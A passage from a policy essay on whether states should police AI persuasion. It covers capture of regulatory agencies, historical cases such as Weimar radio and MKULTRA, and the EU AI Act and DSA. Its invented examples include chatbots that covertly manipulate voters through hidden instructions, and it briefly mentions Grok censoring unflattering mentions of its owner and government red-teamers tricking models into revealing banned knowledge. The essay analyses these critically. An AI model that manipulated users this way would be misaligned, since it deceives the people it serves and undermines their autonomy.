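|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protective power | None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Strong agency | 5% | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Strong agency | 6% | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Strong agency | 7% | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Narrower rule | 5% | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The strong agency reduces total harm if the yearly chance of capture is 5%, leaves it unchanged at 6% and increases it at 7%. In general, a protective power reduces total harm if its yearly chance of capture is smaller than the harm it prevents divided by the harm its capture would cause. For the strong agency that limit is 60 divided by 1,000, or 6%. For the narrower rule it is 40 divided by 200, or 20%, so someone could be far more pessimistic about government and still support the rule. If both arrangements face the same chance of capture, the strong agency does better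 only when that chance is below 2.5% a year.

The totals apply only to this example, but the difference between 5% and 7% reverses the conclusion about the strong agency, and no one could measure so small a difference in advance. Even at 5% a year, capture becomes more likely than not within 14 years.

In constitutional law, Vermeule defends this way of thinking in *The Constitution of Risk*. He distinguishes the ordinary risks that governments deal with, such as floods or terrorism, from the political risks that come from creating institutions and giving them power. He argues that rule-makers should accept some official abuse rather than try to minimize it, because some abuse is an unavoidable by-product of the arrangement that best limits the combined harm from officials and powerful private actors, including harm from officials who fail to act. On that view, a 5% chance of capture may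 be worth accepting, as the table suggests.

Vermeule's opponents favour what he calls precautionary constitutionalism. Harvard Law School's *cautious precautionary principle*, a summary of his book, describes this as the view that if officials could abuse a power, rule-makers should act as if they certainly will. Applied to the invented figures, that view puts the harm in a year at 1,040 for the strong agency and 260 for the narrower rule, so doing nothing looks far better than either. The problem with treating possible abuse as certain is that, on similar assumptions, it would also favour having no police force.

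But the precautionary view has some merit when the probabilities are guesses. Vermeule himself separates risk, where decision-makers can attach probabilities to the outcomes, from uncertainty, where any probabilities are "ungrounded hunches". The capture of an agency for AI persuasion is clearly a case of uncertainty, since few countries have given anyone such a power and none has had it for long. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, is highly sceptical of his preference for flexibility over more rigid precautions. Scepticism is especially warranted here because the officials who estimate the chance of abuse may be the ones who would commit it, and they could easily choose a low figure.

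The calculation also assumes that capture ends. If a captured agency does 200 units of harm a year and voters end this after five years, the total is the 1,000 in the example. If control over what people hear helps the government stay in power for fifty years, the total is 10,000, and the strong agency would be worth having only if the yearly chance of capture was below 0.6%. Private influence could last too, and an estimate of 100 units a year doesn't account for that. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a scenario in which people are so afraid of manipulation by other groups' AI that they let themselves and their children see only material that matches their ideology, until each group is completely isolated.

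Manipulation and capture also affect each other. A party that wins an election through undetected manipulation gets to appoint the agency's director. A captured agency will probably stop blocking manipulation by the government's friends, so the country loses part of the agency's benefit while it is captured. Doing nothing also carries a political risk. Suppose that without an agency there is still a 2% chance each year that the government gains the same control over AI systems by other means, with the same harm of 1,000. The expected harm of doing nothing is then 120, and the strong agency is worthwhile up to a total 8% chance of state control by any route. The agency should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the existing danger.

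Agencies can do harm without being captured. Officials acting in good faith might block a true and useful argument because it looked manipulative. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even a careful effort to make AI truthful could lock in a society's existing biases and assumptions. The table does not include such errors, and they might be more common than capture.

People will also disagree about whether these harms can be measured on the same scale. Someone who thinks that a state wrongs its citizens whenever it suppresses an argument will not accept that preventing enough private manipulation makes up for it. A parent whose child has been harmed may be just as unwilling to accept a judgment based on averages. Averages also hide who suffers. A captured agency would mostly hurt the government's critics, while the benefits of protection might go to people who rarely disagree with the government.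 Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity can't settle how much risk one group should bear to protect the other.

### Which danger is worse

The American political theorist Judith Shklar is a classic source of the argument for fearing the state more. Her "liberalism of fear" holds that politics should first prevent cruelty and the fear it causes. Hall (2023), in *Complacent and Conservative?*, explains that she thought many things could cause such fear but that governments were overwhelmingly responsible for it. Because rulers and ruled are unequal, everybody always has some reason to fear government, and the poor and weak usually suffer most when officials abuse their power.

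AI does not change the basis of this argument. A company can mislead, flatter or cut off a user, but it cannot imprison him for his replies. It usually has competitors, while a state has no domestic rival that can lawfully resist its orders. A state can also control private persuasion by giving every supplier in the country the same instruction, as China's rules in effect do. A supplier that wanted to control the state would have to use lobbying, money or its influence on voters, and other companies and officials could oppose it.

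But Shklar's main concern was force, and AI persuasion often works without any. Levine, in *four tendencies in liberalism*, quotes her description of government as an "inequality of military, police, and persuasive power". The government's advantage in persuasive power is no longer so clear. An AI supplier with hundreds of millions of users may have more conversations with a country's citizens in a week than that country's ministries have in a year. According to Hall, Shklar wanted political power to be divided repeatedly, and she also wanted voluntary associations that could check powerful private bodies as well as governments.

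Radsch considers corporations the central danger. She argues that a handful of them own the models, the data and the means of distribution, and that their profits depend on holding attention and predicting behaviour. In her view, there are no clear limits on how they may interfere with people's mental autonomy, and nothing obliges a chatbot to act in its user's interest. This overstates the gap in the law, at least in Europe, where the AI Act forbids certain manipulative techniques, but she is right that voters cannot remove the companies' executives. Switching to a rival helps only if the rival behaves differently, and users have no reason to switch unless they know something is wrong.

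The comparison is partly one between a rare catastrophe and a common harm. In a country with working courts and a free press, companies probably do more to manipulate people in an ordinary year than the government does, simply because they have more conversations and a commercial motive in most of them. At their worst, though, states are more dangerous, since a government can use force against people who try to leave, complain or report what it has done. The worst private outcome probably also involves the state, because a company that wanted lasting control over public belief would need the law to keep competitors away. (The philosopher Philip Pettit treats domination by private parties and domination by the state as separate wrongs, so that ending one does not excuse the other.)

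Radsch worries about this combination too. She recalls that Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of both Trump and Musk, and asks whether Trump could demand the same compliance from AI developers that he has sought from universities and museums. She proposes breaking up the companies' power and imposing legal duties on them. The Cato Institute fears much the same demands but concludes nearly the opposite, that the government needs tighter limits. The two remedies are partly compatible, because a government can more easily pressure three large suppliers than thirty. A rule that separates models from distribution might therefore weaken both dangers, provided officials can't use the threat of separation to extract favours.

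If a state does nothing, governments that want to use AI for persuasion also remain free to do so. *Risks from AI persuasion* reports that the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department has published plans for what it calls "thought management", which include monitoring individuals' beliefs and creating personalized content. These plans don't show that a working system exists, and the essay also cites a study of data from 2016 that found no automation in China's state propaganda at the time. Still, a democratic government could buy the same tools. Where no law restricts hidden AI persuasion, a ruling party that secretly uses chatbots to discourage opposition voters may not be breaking any rule about AI.

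Even if the law banned such persuasion, an agency that the prime minister appoints would be unlikely to enforce the ban against the prime minister. The first director in the invented case acted against a candidate's backers. To act against her own government's chatbot, she would have needed the same inspectors, access to the hidden instruction and the conversation records, and a job that the prime minister could not take away. Without that job security, the law would restrain the opposition and private companies but not the government, which is the most powerful persuader. If opposition parties and ordinary voters could bring cases to court, they would have less information than the agency, but the government could not dismiss them.

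## Historical cases of government powers against propaganda

Past cases show how government powers against propaganda are captured and what has sometimes prevented it, but they don't give a reliable yearly rate of capture. The best measured case is German radio between 1929 and 1933. A democratic government used its control of broadcasting against extremists, and the Nazis then took over that control. Economists have estimated how many votes control of radio affected in each period.

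### German radio from 1929 to 1933

The German postal service and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924. At first the companies chose their own programmes, mostly concerts, plays, lectures and sport, and avoided politics. In 1929 German nationalists organized a referendum on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles. Their leader, Alfred Hugenberg, owned a newspaper and film empire, so the government also had to worry about a private owner's power over belief. It responded by broadcasting political news slanted in its favour. It allowed other parties airtime, except the Nazis and the Communists.

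Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated how radio affected the Nazi vote. Towns with good reception differed from towns without it in many other ways, so the team followed the same places from one election to the next to remove the influence of any characteristics that stayed constant. To find out who could listen, they used subscription records from 1931 to 1933. They also calculated signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between, since two similar towns might have different reception only because a hill blocked the signal to one of them.

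In the September 1930 election, the Nazi vote grew less in places that could receive the broadcasts. The team estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote instead of 18.2%. Radio also seems to have reduced support for the 1929 referendum and helped President Hindenburg against Hitler in 1932.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his government immediately put Nazi propaganda on the radio. In the election five weeks later, the Nazi vote grew more where people could receive broadcasts. The party won 43.9%, and Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have won 41.0% if the transmitters had gone off the air in January. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November.

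The reversal makes these estimates fairly convincing. If towns with good reception had simply been less friendly to the Nazis, radio would not appear to help the party in 1933. The team also found no effect of radio on outcomes from before the political news began. But in early 1933 the new government also arrested Communist leaders, and its supporters attacked Social Democratic meetings. If this happened more often in places with good reception, intimidation would account for some of the 2.9 points.

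The 4.1 points are the difference between having slanted radio and having no radio at all. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of keeping the Nazis off the air from the effect of the government's own news, so defenders of the ban on extremists can't credit the ban with the whole difference. It also doesn't measure what a balanced service would have achieved.

Neither estimate suggests that radio decided whether the republic survived. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, mostly while the stations opposed the party. In March 1933 the Nazis and their nationalist allies, who won about 8%, together had a narrow majority, which they might have missed with 2.9 points fewer. But the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, needed two-thirds of the votes. It passed because the Centre Party supported it and the Communist deputies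 were in custody or in hiding. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. The historian Zimmermann thinks such boasts have misled later scholars into overrating propaganda. The estimates fall between these two views.

Once the dictatorship was secure, elections no longer measured opinion, so Adena and colleagues looked at antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and at deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio increased both overall, most of all in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the team traced partly through pogroms during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. It reduced both in places that had a sizable Jewish community but no such history. Broadcasts that only told people they could attack Jews without punishment would not be expected to reduce denunciations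 anywhere, so some listeners seem to have changed their minds, some of them in the opposite direction from the one the regime wanted. The result is encouraging about people who already reject a message, but their resistance gave little protection in towns where many people were ready to believe it.

### What the reform of 1932 contributed

Franz von Papen, a conservative whom Hindenburg appointed chancellor in June 1932, reorganized radio seven months before Hitler took office. According to an exhibition essay by Schirn, a gallery in Frankfurt, many people thought the existing censorship was too weak, and Papen's government nationalized the stations, gave them standard guidelines and dismissed many of the staff it disliked. It also abolished the committees through which the political parties had supervised broadcasts, and described this as taking politics out of radio. Papen also removed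 Kurt Häntzschel, the left-liberal official responsible for press, radio and film in the Interior Ministry, according to the media historian Jürgen Wilke.

The common claim that democrats, or at least conservatives, built the radio system Hitler used through this reform is partly right. When a Nazi became interior minister in January 1933, he had no private shareholders or party committees to overcome before the campaign. But much of the central control existed before Papen, since the government had been able to impose its own news on all nine companies since 1929. The reform also did not turn the stations into Nazi ones, as Adena and colleagues find that radio still reduced the party's vote in the 1932 elections. Nobody has separated the reform's effect from that of other factors. It most likely saved the Nazis some weeks, which mattered because they had only five before the vote.

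Dispersed ownership slowed the Nazi takeover of Germany's newspapers but could not prevent it once the regime also controlled the police and the courts. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum counts more than 4,700 newspapers in Germany in 1933, of which 81% were locally owned and fewer than 3% were under Nazi control. The regime could not take over so many in a month, though it could ban the Communist and Social Democratic ones. The museum's *The Press in the Third Reich* reports that no more than 1,100 papers remained by 1944, and that about half of those still had private or institutional owners but printed what the Propaganda Ministry's directives allowed. Peru's government later used bribes to control privately owned television.

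Hadamovsky (1933), a Nazi who became a senior official of the national broadcaster, observed in *Propaganda and National Power* that a newspaper reader can check one paper against others and switch if it lies, while a German radio listener "has no choice". He wanted the state to use this. He also described how the Nazis had prepared before they could broadcast. They organized about 3,000 listening rooms inside a national federation of radio listeners and threw out its nationalist board in December 1931. The federation was demanding the "immediate and unlimited politicization of the radio" more than a year before Hitler could order it. Hadamovsky's book is propaganda, and he exaggerates the importance of organizers like himself, but a party can evidently start preparing to use a power before it holds office.

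Four chancellors had held the power to slant the news in less than four years when Hitler became the fifth in January 1933. The people who introduced that power had lost office in March 1930.

### West Germany's answer

After the Second World War, the Western Allies set up separate regional broadcasters, and the West German states kept them. Public bodies ran these broadcasters, with councils that included representatives of churches, unions, parties and other groups. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer challenged this arrangement in 1960 by founding a company to run a second television channel. The states refused to take part, so the federal government held all the shares.

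Several states governed by his opponents went to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 28 February 1961 it ruled that the federal government could regulate the technical side of transmission, but that organizing broadcasting was a matter for the states. It added that freedom of broadcasting prevents any law, including a state law, from handing the medium over to the government or to any one group in society, and that all the important groups must have some influence and a chance to be heard. The states then founded the second channel themselves as a joint broadcaster, ZDF.

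State governments can want control too, and they had a lot of it at ZDF. In 2009 the broadcaster's administrative board refused to extend the contract of its chief editor, Nikolaus Brender, although ZDF's director wanted to keep him. Critics blamed conservative politicians on the board. The states of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg challenged the rules on ZDF's boards in the Constitutional Court. At the time, politicians, officials and party representatives made up more than 40% of the members. In March 2014 the court limited them to a third of each board and ruled that governments may not have a decisive influence over the choice of the other members. One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought this too lenient and wanted the boards to be largely free of state representatives.

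These rulings limit who holds power over broadcasting instead of defining which broadcasts are manipulative. This avoids most disputes over definitions, but someone still has to decide which groups in society are important enough for a board seat. Parties can also work through sympathetic members who hold no office, and informal groups of left-leaning and right-leaning members have long coordinated their votes on ZDF's boards. It would be hard to prove that the design protected West German democracy, which also had a free press, a growing economy and allies who wanted it to last.

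The Weimar broadcasting companies were also regional, and Papen could still reorganize them within months, so regional division alone did not protect them from government control. Adenauer's government was far more secure than Papen's, but a court stopped him before his channel went on the air, and he complied.

### The Fairness Doctrine

American regulators tried to correct one-sided broadcasting by requiring more speech. The Fairness Doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out in 1949, required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. The FCC did not require equal time or choose which views stations aired. A related rule gave people attacked in a broadcast a right to reply. From 1963, a station that ran a paid programme on one side of an issue might also have to carry the other side for free.

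These rules cost small stations far more than big networks. Many conservative preachers and commentators in the 1960s bought time on small stations, and an owner who received a complaint faced legal fees and unpaid airtime. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described in a 1976 book how Democrats around Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had used this by paying to have right-wing programmes monitored and encouraging demands for replies. Bill Ruder, an official in Kennedy's Commerce Department, told Friendly that the strategy was to make such programmes too expensive for stations to continue. Paul Matzko's history *The Radio Right* (2020) also describes tax investigations of conservative groups and calls the whole effort a highly successful campaign of government censorship.

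One complaint reached the Supreme Court. It began in 1964, when the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. Cook had written a book against Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, and he asked for free time to reply to Hargis. In 1969 the court unanimously upheld the rules, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce and the government had to decide who got them. Friendly later reported that Democrats had helped to arrange Cook's work and that the justices had not known this.

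It is uncertain how much damage the campaign did. Organizers tend to exaggerate their success, and the broadcasters had good reason to blame the government for every cancelled contract. The FCC almost never took away a licence over fairness. The best-known exception is WXUR, a station linked to the preacher Carl McIntire. An appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 1972, mainly because the station had misled the FCC about its plans. But even a weak threat can lead the owner of one small station to drop a programme they don't feel strongly about.

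The fairness doctrine also had good effects that its critics seldom mention. In 1967 the FCC applied it to cigarette advertising, and stations had to broadcast free warnings about smoking. No official had to rule that the advertisements were false. The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987, and political talk radio, most of it conservative, expanded quickly afterwards. That fits the claim that the rule had discouraged such programmes, although music was also moving from AM to FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast.

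In the invented case, the second director had to stretch the law's wording or use the telephone. The Democrats didn't have to do either, because the doctrine relied on complaints from the public and they supplied the complaints. So a rule that leaves officials little discretion over content can still serve a faction if the faction can choose whom to burden with it.

### The CIA and the fear of brainwashing

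During the Korean War, captured American airmen confessed to germ warfare that the United States denied, and eventually 21 American prisoners chose to stay with the Communists. The journalist Edward Hunter had recently popularized the word "brainwashing", and many Americans concluded that the enemy had a science for controlling minds. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave a speech on the Communists' "brain warfare". Three days later he approved MKULTRA, a secret programme to study drugs, hypnosis and other ways of controlling behaviour.

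The fear of communist brainwashing was largely mistaken. Two doctors at Cornell, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, studied communist interrogation at the CIA's request and reported in 1956 that it relied on isolation, exhaustion and constant pressure, which police forces had long used. MKULTRA, the CIA's mind-control research program, continued into the 1960s anyway. The CIA gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it, including Frank Olson, an army scientist, who fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days later. It also helped fund the work of the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, who repeatedly played recorded messages to patients in Montreal after weakening them with electric shocks and long drugged sleep.

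A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the drug research in the mid-1970s and found that its defensive purpose had soon become secondary. This was predictable, because researchers had to try to control a mind to learn whether an enemy could. A method that worked would have been just as useful to the CIA, though the researchers never found a reliable one.

In MKULTRA, a government that feared manipulation began to practise it, in secrecy that the fear itself seemed to justify. Unlike the protective powers an election agency would have, the programme gave nobody authority over speech. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered the files destroyed in 1973, and much of what the public knows comes from financial records that survived by accident. Government research on AI persuasion raises the same difficulty, because the transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute uses to measure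 the danger could also train a more persuasive model. Unlike MKULTRA, however, the institute pays volunteers and publishes its methods and results.

### The Disinformation Governance Board

In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The department said the board would coordinate the department's existing work against disinformation, such as Russian campaigns and smugglers' false promises to migrants. It also said the board could not order anyone to remove anything. But the department explained very little at first. The board's name sounded like a claim to govern the truth, and the department has armed officers. Opponents called the board a Ministry of Truth. They also attacked the politics of its director, the researcher Nina Jankowicz, who received threats.

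The department paused the board on 18 May, three weeks after the news broke, and Jankowicz resigned. An advisory council then concluded that the department should continue its work on disinformation but did not need a separate board. The department closed the board in August.

Critics can point to documents that two Republican senators released that June, including staff notes for a meeting with Twitter executives about working together. An office that can't give orders can still apply informal pressure, especially when its department has other business with the company. Supporters can reply that the board never had time to do anything wrong, and that officials need to coordinate somewhere. Both arguments are correct but limited, so the case is poor evidence of capture. It does show that in a country with an active opposition, public suspicion can stop a protective body very quickly, whether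 or not the body deserves it. France and Sweden, by contrast, have kept agencies that counter foreign influence running for years.

### Where AI is different

Most of these governments were responding to a danger that was real or that serious people believed in. The German republic had enemies, and so did the United States in 1953. Even well-written laws could be misused after a change of government, as in Germany, or when enough people were willing to file complaints, as in the United States. The public often found out late. Friendly's account appeared more than ten years after the campaign, and the CIA had burned most of its files before the senators asked for them.

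Detection is likely to be harder with AI, because a chatbot answers in private and may give different people different answers. A broadcast sends the same words to everyone, so in 1933 a Social Democrat with a radio could hear what the Nazis were telling his neighbours, and in 1964 paid monitors could listen and take notes.

Control of a chatbot could also change hands faster. The Nazis had to replace staff, write programmes and schedule speeches, while a chatbot's supplier can change a hidden instruction in minutes. Radio propaganda could not adjust to a hostile listener, which may be one reason it backfired. A chatbot can respond to an objection by trying a different approach. In the British experiments of 2025, the most persuasive combination of techniques shifted the views of people who initially disagreed more than those of the average participant, but the experiments covered ordinary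 policies, not anything like racial hatred.

In other ways, AI is harder for governments to control than broadcasting. Because frequencies were scarce, governments had a reason to license every station and an easy way to close one. Language models have no such limit, and people can run some of them on their own computers, where a minister cannot cut off access by pressuring a supplier. How much this helps depends on how many people use those models. The CIA's experience may be the least reassuring case, because its methods failed and so gave the government nothing effective to misuse, whereas chatbots have a measurable persuasive effect.

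### The cases nobody remembers

Historians and campaigners remember Weimar radio and MKULTRA because they ended badly, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often protective powers go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that legislatures have created 200 such powers and factions have captured five. If those five and ten of the others become famous, a third of the famous powers were captured, although only 2.5% of all 200 were.

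Some of these powers have had uneventful histories. British law has required commercial television to treat political controversies with due impartiality since 1954, and governments of both main parties have held office without turning the news into their mouthpiece. People dispute particular decisions, but few would call the rule a propaganda tool. In the United States, the Fairness Doctrine led to anti-smoking messages as well as the better-known campaign against conservative preachers.

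The bias can also make government look better than it is. A successful capture may leave no evidence, particularly when officials use informal pressure. If Ruder had kept quiet, the Fairness Doctrine might look like another uneventful case. Lists of this kind also leave out countries that suffered because they had no protective power, since people don't think of a missing agency as an event. Hugenberg's newspapers had been attacking the republic for years before the government broadcast any political news. To estimate the rate properly, researchers would have to start with every protective power that a set of countries created or rejected, before knowing how any of them turned out.

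## How much discretion each kind of rule gives the state

Nobody knows how often factions capture protective powers, but legislators can limit the discretion those powers give officials. Four questions give a fair idea of how much discretion a rule allows. What has to happen before anyone can use it? Who decides whether that has happened? Do they decide before or after the public hears the speech? Who can appeal?

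The invented election law does badly on all four. It doesn't define the phrase that triggers it, and a director whom the prime minister can dismiss decides what the phrase means. She can block a chatbot mid-campaign, when a successful appeal may come too late. Nobody can appeal against her successor's telephone call. A tighter rule would have given both directors less discretion, but some of the tightest rules would also have let the companion chatbot continue until polling day.

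### Labels and fixed settings

A duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine leaves officials very little to interpret. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design chatbots so that users know they are not dealing with a human, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Organizations that publish deep fakes, or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, must label them. An inspector only has to look at the screen to check compliance, and a supplier who disagrees can show a judge what the inspector saw.

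The European Commission expects visible labels to reduce both deception and harmful effects on people's opinions. Labels probably reduce deception by suppliers who obey the law, but a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice won't add one. The evidence on opinions is discouraging, since neither the labels in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite nor the advance notice in the election experiments stopped AI from persuading people. The Commission concedes in a footnote to its guidelines that a chatbot may distort people's behaviour despite the notice.

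A more informative label might have more effect, as the warning of political bias did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. But someone has to decide which chatbots deserve that warning, and a government official with that power can attach it to a chatbot for explaining what a pension reform will cost.

The fixed defaults in California's Adam's Law, such as the two-hour limit for minors, give the state about as little discretion as a rule requiring AI labels, because compliance can be checked by measuring time. They don't protect adults or address slanted answers. The law's clause on "excessive" flattery covers some of what the defaults miss, but it leaves far more to the state's judgement.

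### Liability for proven harm

In a claim for damages, the person harmed, not an official, decides whether to sue, though judges have more to weigh than they do under a labelling rule. That person must prove that the chatbot caused the harm. A court then decides, and either side can usually appeal. The European Commission notes that the AI Act's bans don't affect these claims, and that national law or the EU's 2024 directive on defective products sets their conditions.

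This suits the case of a companion chatbot that encouraged a user to hurt himself, because there is a victim, a record of the conversation and an injury that courts are used to valuing. It works badly for elections. If the companion chatbot in the invented case talked a woman out of voting, she would have to find out about the hidden instruction, show that she would otherwise have voted, and persuade a judge that a lost vote is worth money. Even if thousands of people won such cases, the candidate would already be in office.

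Liability still gives the state some influence over speech, because a supplier that fears heavy damages may keep its chatbot away from any subject that could lead to a lawsuit. A political party could encourage this avoidance by paying for lawsuits, much as Democrats encouraged complaints under the Fairness Doctrine. But unlike the people who demanded free airtime, each plaintiff would have to prove an injury.

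### Limits on data

Rules about data let an inspector check what data a supplier used instead of judging what its chatbot said. According to the European Commission's summary, the EU's regulation on political advertising bans online political advertisements that profile people using the kinds of personal data EU law treats as especially sensitive. Otherwise, advertisers may target people only with data collected from those people and with their explicit consent. They must also disclose any use of AI in the targeting.

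These conditions separate the two invented chatbots fairly well. The companion chatbot was running a paid campaign for a candidate, and it used fears that people had confided to it because they believed it was a companion. If a conversation can count as an advertisement, which a court might have to decide, the scheme is unlawful whatever the definition of manipulation. The rule would probably not apply to the pension chatbot, because nobody had paid its supplier to criticize the reform.

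The rule doesn't cover persuasion that needs no personal data, which seems to be most persuasion, judging by the British experiments. Consent rules therefore protect people's privacy more than the independence of their opinions. Enforcing them also requires access to suppliers' records, and in the invented case those records showed how people meant to vote.

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Martin Skladany, an American law professor, proposes "datarails", a legal ban on training AI models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. The banned subjects would include loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain), herd behaviour, anchoring, and how rewards or time pressure affect decisions. Suppliers would have to document what they had left out and hand over random samples of their training text. Governments could try to trick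 the models into revealing banned knowledge and pay outside hackers who succeeded.

His main argument is that programmers can't foresee every harmful thing a model might write or every trick for getting around its restrictions, but they can inspect a collection of text before they train on it. He points out that Colorado requires consent for the use of a person's neural data but does not stop AI companies from using published research about everyone's weaknesses. He would allow exceptions for specialized medical and educational systems.

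The British experiments give the proposal little support, because supplying facts worked better there than techniques that persuasion researchers favour. A model could also learn from any collection of campaign speeches to begin with what a pensioner stands to lose, without reading about loss aversion. Skladany accepts that AI might work out human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but thinks this is no reason to give up now. The ban would also hurt users, because a chatbot that knew nothing about framing or anchoring could not explain how a salesman was using these techniques on them.

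Writing the list takes a great deal of judgement, even if checking a model against it may take little. Skladany wants policymakers to keep the list and expects them to add subjects as research advances. To show that subjects can be removed, he cites China's success in removing discussion of the Tiananmen Square massacre from its internet. The technical point is fair, but the example is alarming because his proposal would give officials in a democracy the same kind of tool. A ban on training text also takes effect before the model exists, so users never find out what the model might otherwise have produced.

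### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. The Commission published guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect and, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), adopted them that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

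The ban resembles the hypothetical agency's power to block chatbots that manipulate voters, but it applies only when four conditions are all met. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm.

The easiest condition to meet is that someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. The European Commission says this covers public authorities as well as companies, so a ministry that ran a manipulative chatbot could break the same law as the companion chatbot's supplier. However, each country decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies.

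The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. The AI Act defines none of these terms. According to the European Commission, subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A model might have learned to manipulate from its training text or from people's approval of its answers. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the supplier has taken proper precautions.

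A hidden instruction to link each user's fears to a rival candidate clearly meets this condition. The pension chatbot is harder to classify. Its answers were accurate, but the European Commission describes persuasion as transparent influence that explains the system's objectives and functioning, and the chatbot did not tell users it had estimated their incomes. The new director could use that omission against it. The Commission's description also spans competing philosophical definitions of manipulation. It says manipulation is covert "in most cases", but the ban extends to influence that people notice and cannot resist. The law blog EU Law Analysis (2025) finds a similar difficulty with advertising in ChatGPT. Users tend to treat the chatbot as a confidant, and it is hard to say when an advertisement exploits that tendency as a psychological weakness.

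The technique must also aim to materially distort behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Following consumer law, the European Commission tells authorities to consider how the average member of the targeted group would react, or how a particular person would react if the manipulation is highly personalized. Authorities do not have to show that the distortion has already happened. This would have helped the director who blocked the companion chatbot, since she had no proof that anyone had changed their vote.

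It would help her successor too. The Court of Justice has ruled that even accurate information can mislead consumers if a trader presents it in a distorting way, and he could argue that the chatbot's answer does this by opening with a pensioner's losses. But the European Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the available options and their risks and benefits, so he would have to explain how learning the cost of a reform makes someone less informed. His case would be stronger if the chatbot had left out the benefits.

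Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission lists the main types as physical, psychological, financial and economic, and says these may combine with wider harm to society. If a chatbot frightens people into staying at home on polling day, they lose their say in the election, which is important but isn't clearly on that list. The director could argue that the fear was psychological harm, that there were two million users, and that an election is hard to rerun. The Commission does tell authorities to consider scale and reversibility, but it also says that the effect on individuals must always be significant. It adds that authorities should read the bans narrowly because they carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

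The ban might therefore miss the companion chatbot, which almost certainly counts as manipulation under all four definitions that theorists and governments use. The harm condition also does the most to protect the pension chatbot, because an official would have to argue that a voter suffered significant harm by learning something true about her pension and acting on it.

Her successor might find it easier to use the neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. He would still have to show significant harm, but not that anyone became less able to make an informed decision. The European Commission also recommends precaution with such groups when the risk is uncertain. His stated reason for blocking the chatbot, that it exploited older people's anxiety about money, seems to fit this ban.

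National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce these bans. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, but a pensioner who wants a blocked chatbot back cannot use this right to get it restored. If a case affects several countries, the Commission decides whether the practice is prohibited. Authorities can step in before harm occurs, but suppliers do not need advance permission.

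### ChatGPT and systemic risk

Europe's other main rule is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which does not require anyone to identify a manipulative technique. In a press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

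*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists further duties. OpenAI must undergo independent audits, publish reports and give researchers data. It must also keep a public archive of the advertisements in ChatGPT, which it had announced for Europe a few weeks earlier.

Even deciding who must obey these duties required judgement. The 45 million threshold is exact, but the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT writes answers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which urged the Commission in February to designate chatbots, said the real legal question was whether ChatGPT fit this definition, since its search feature already had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports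 that the Commission settled the question by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

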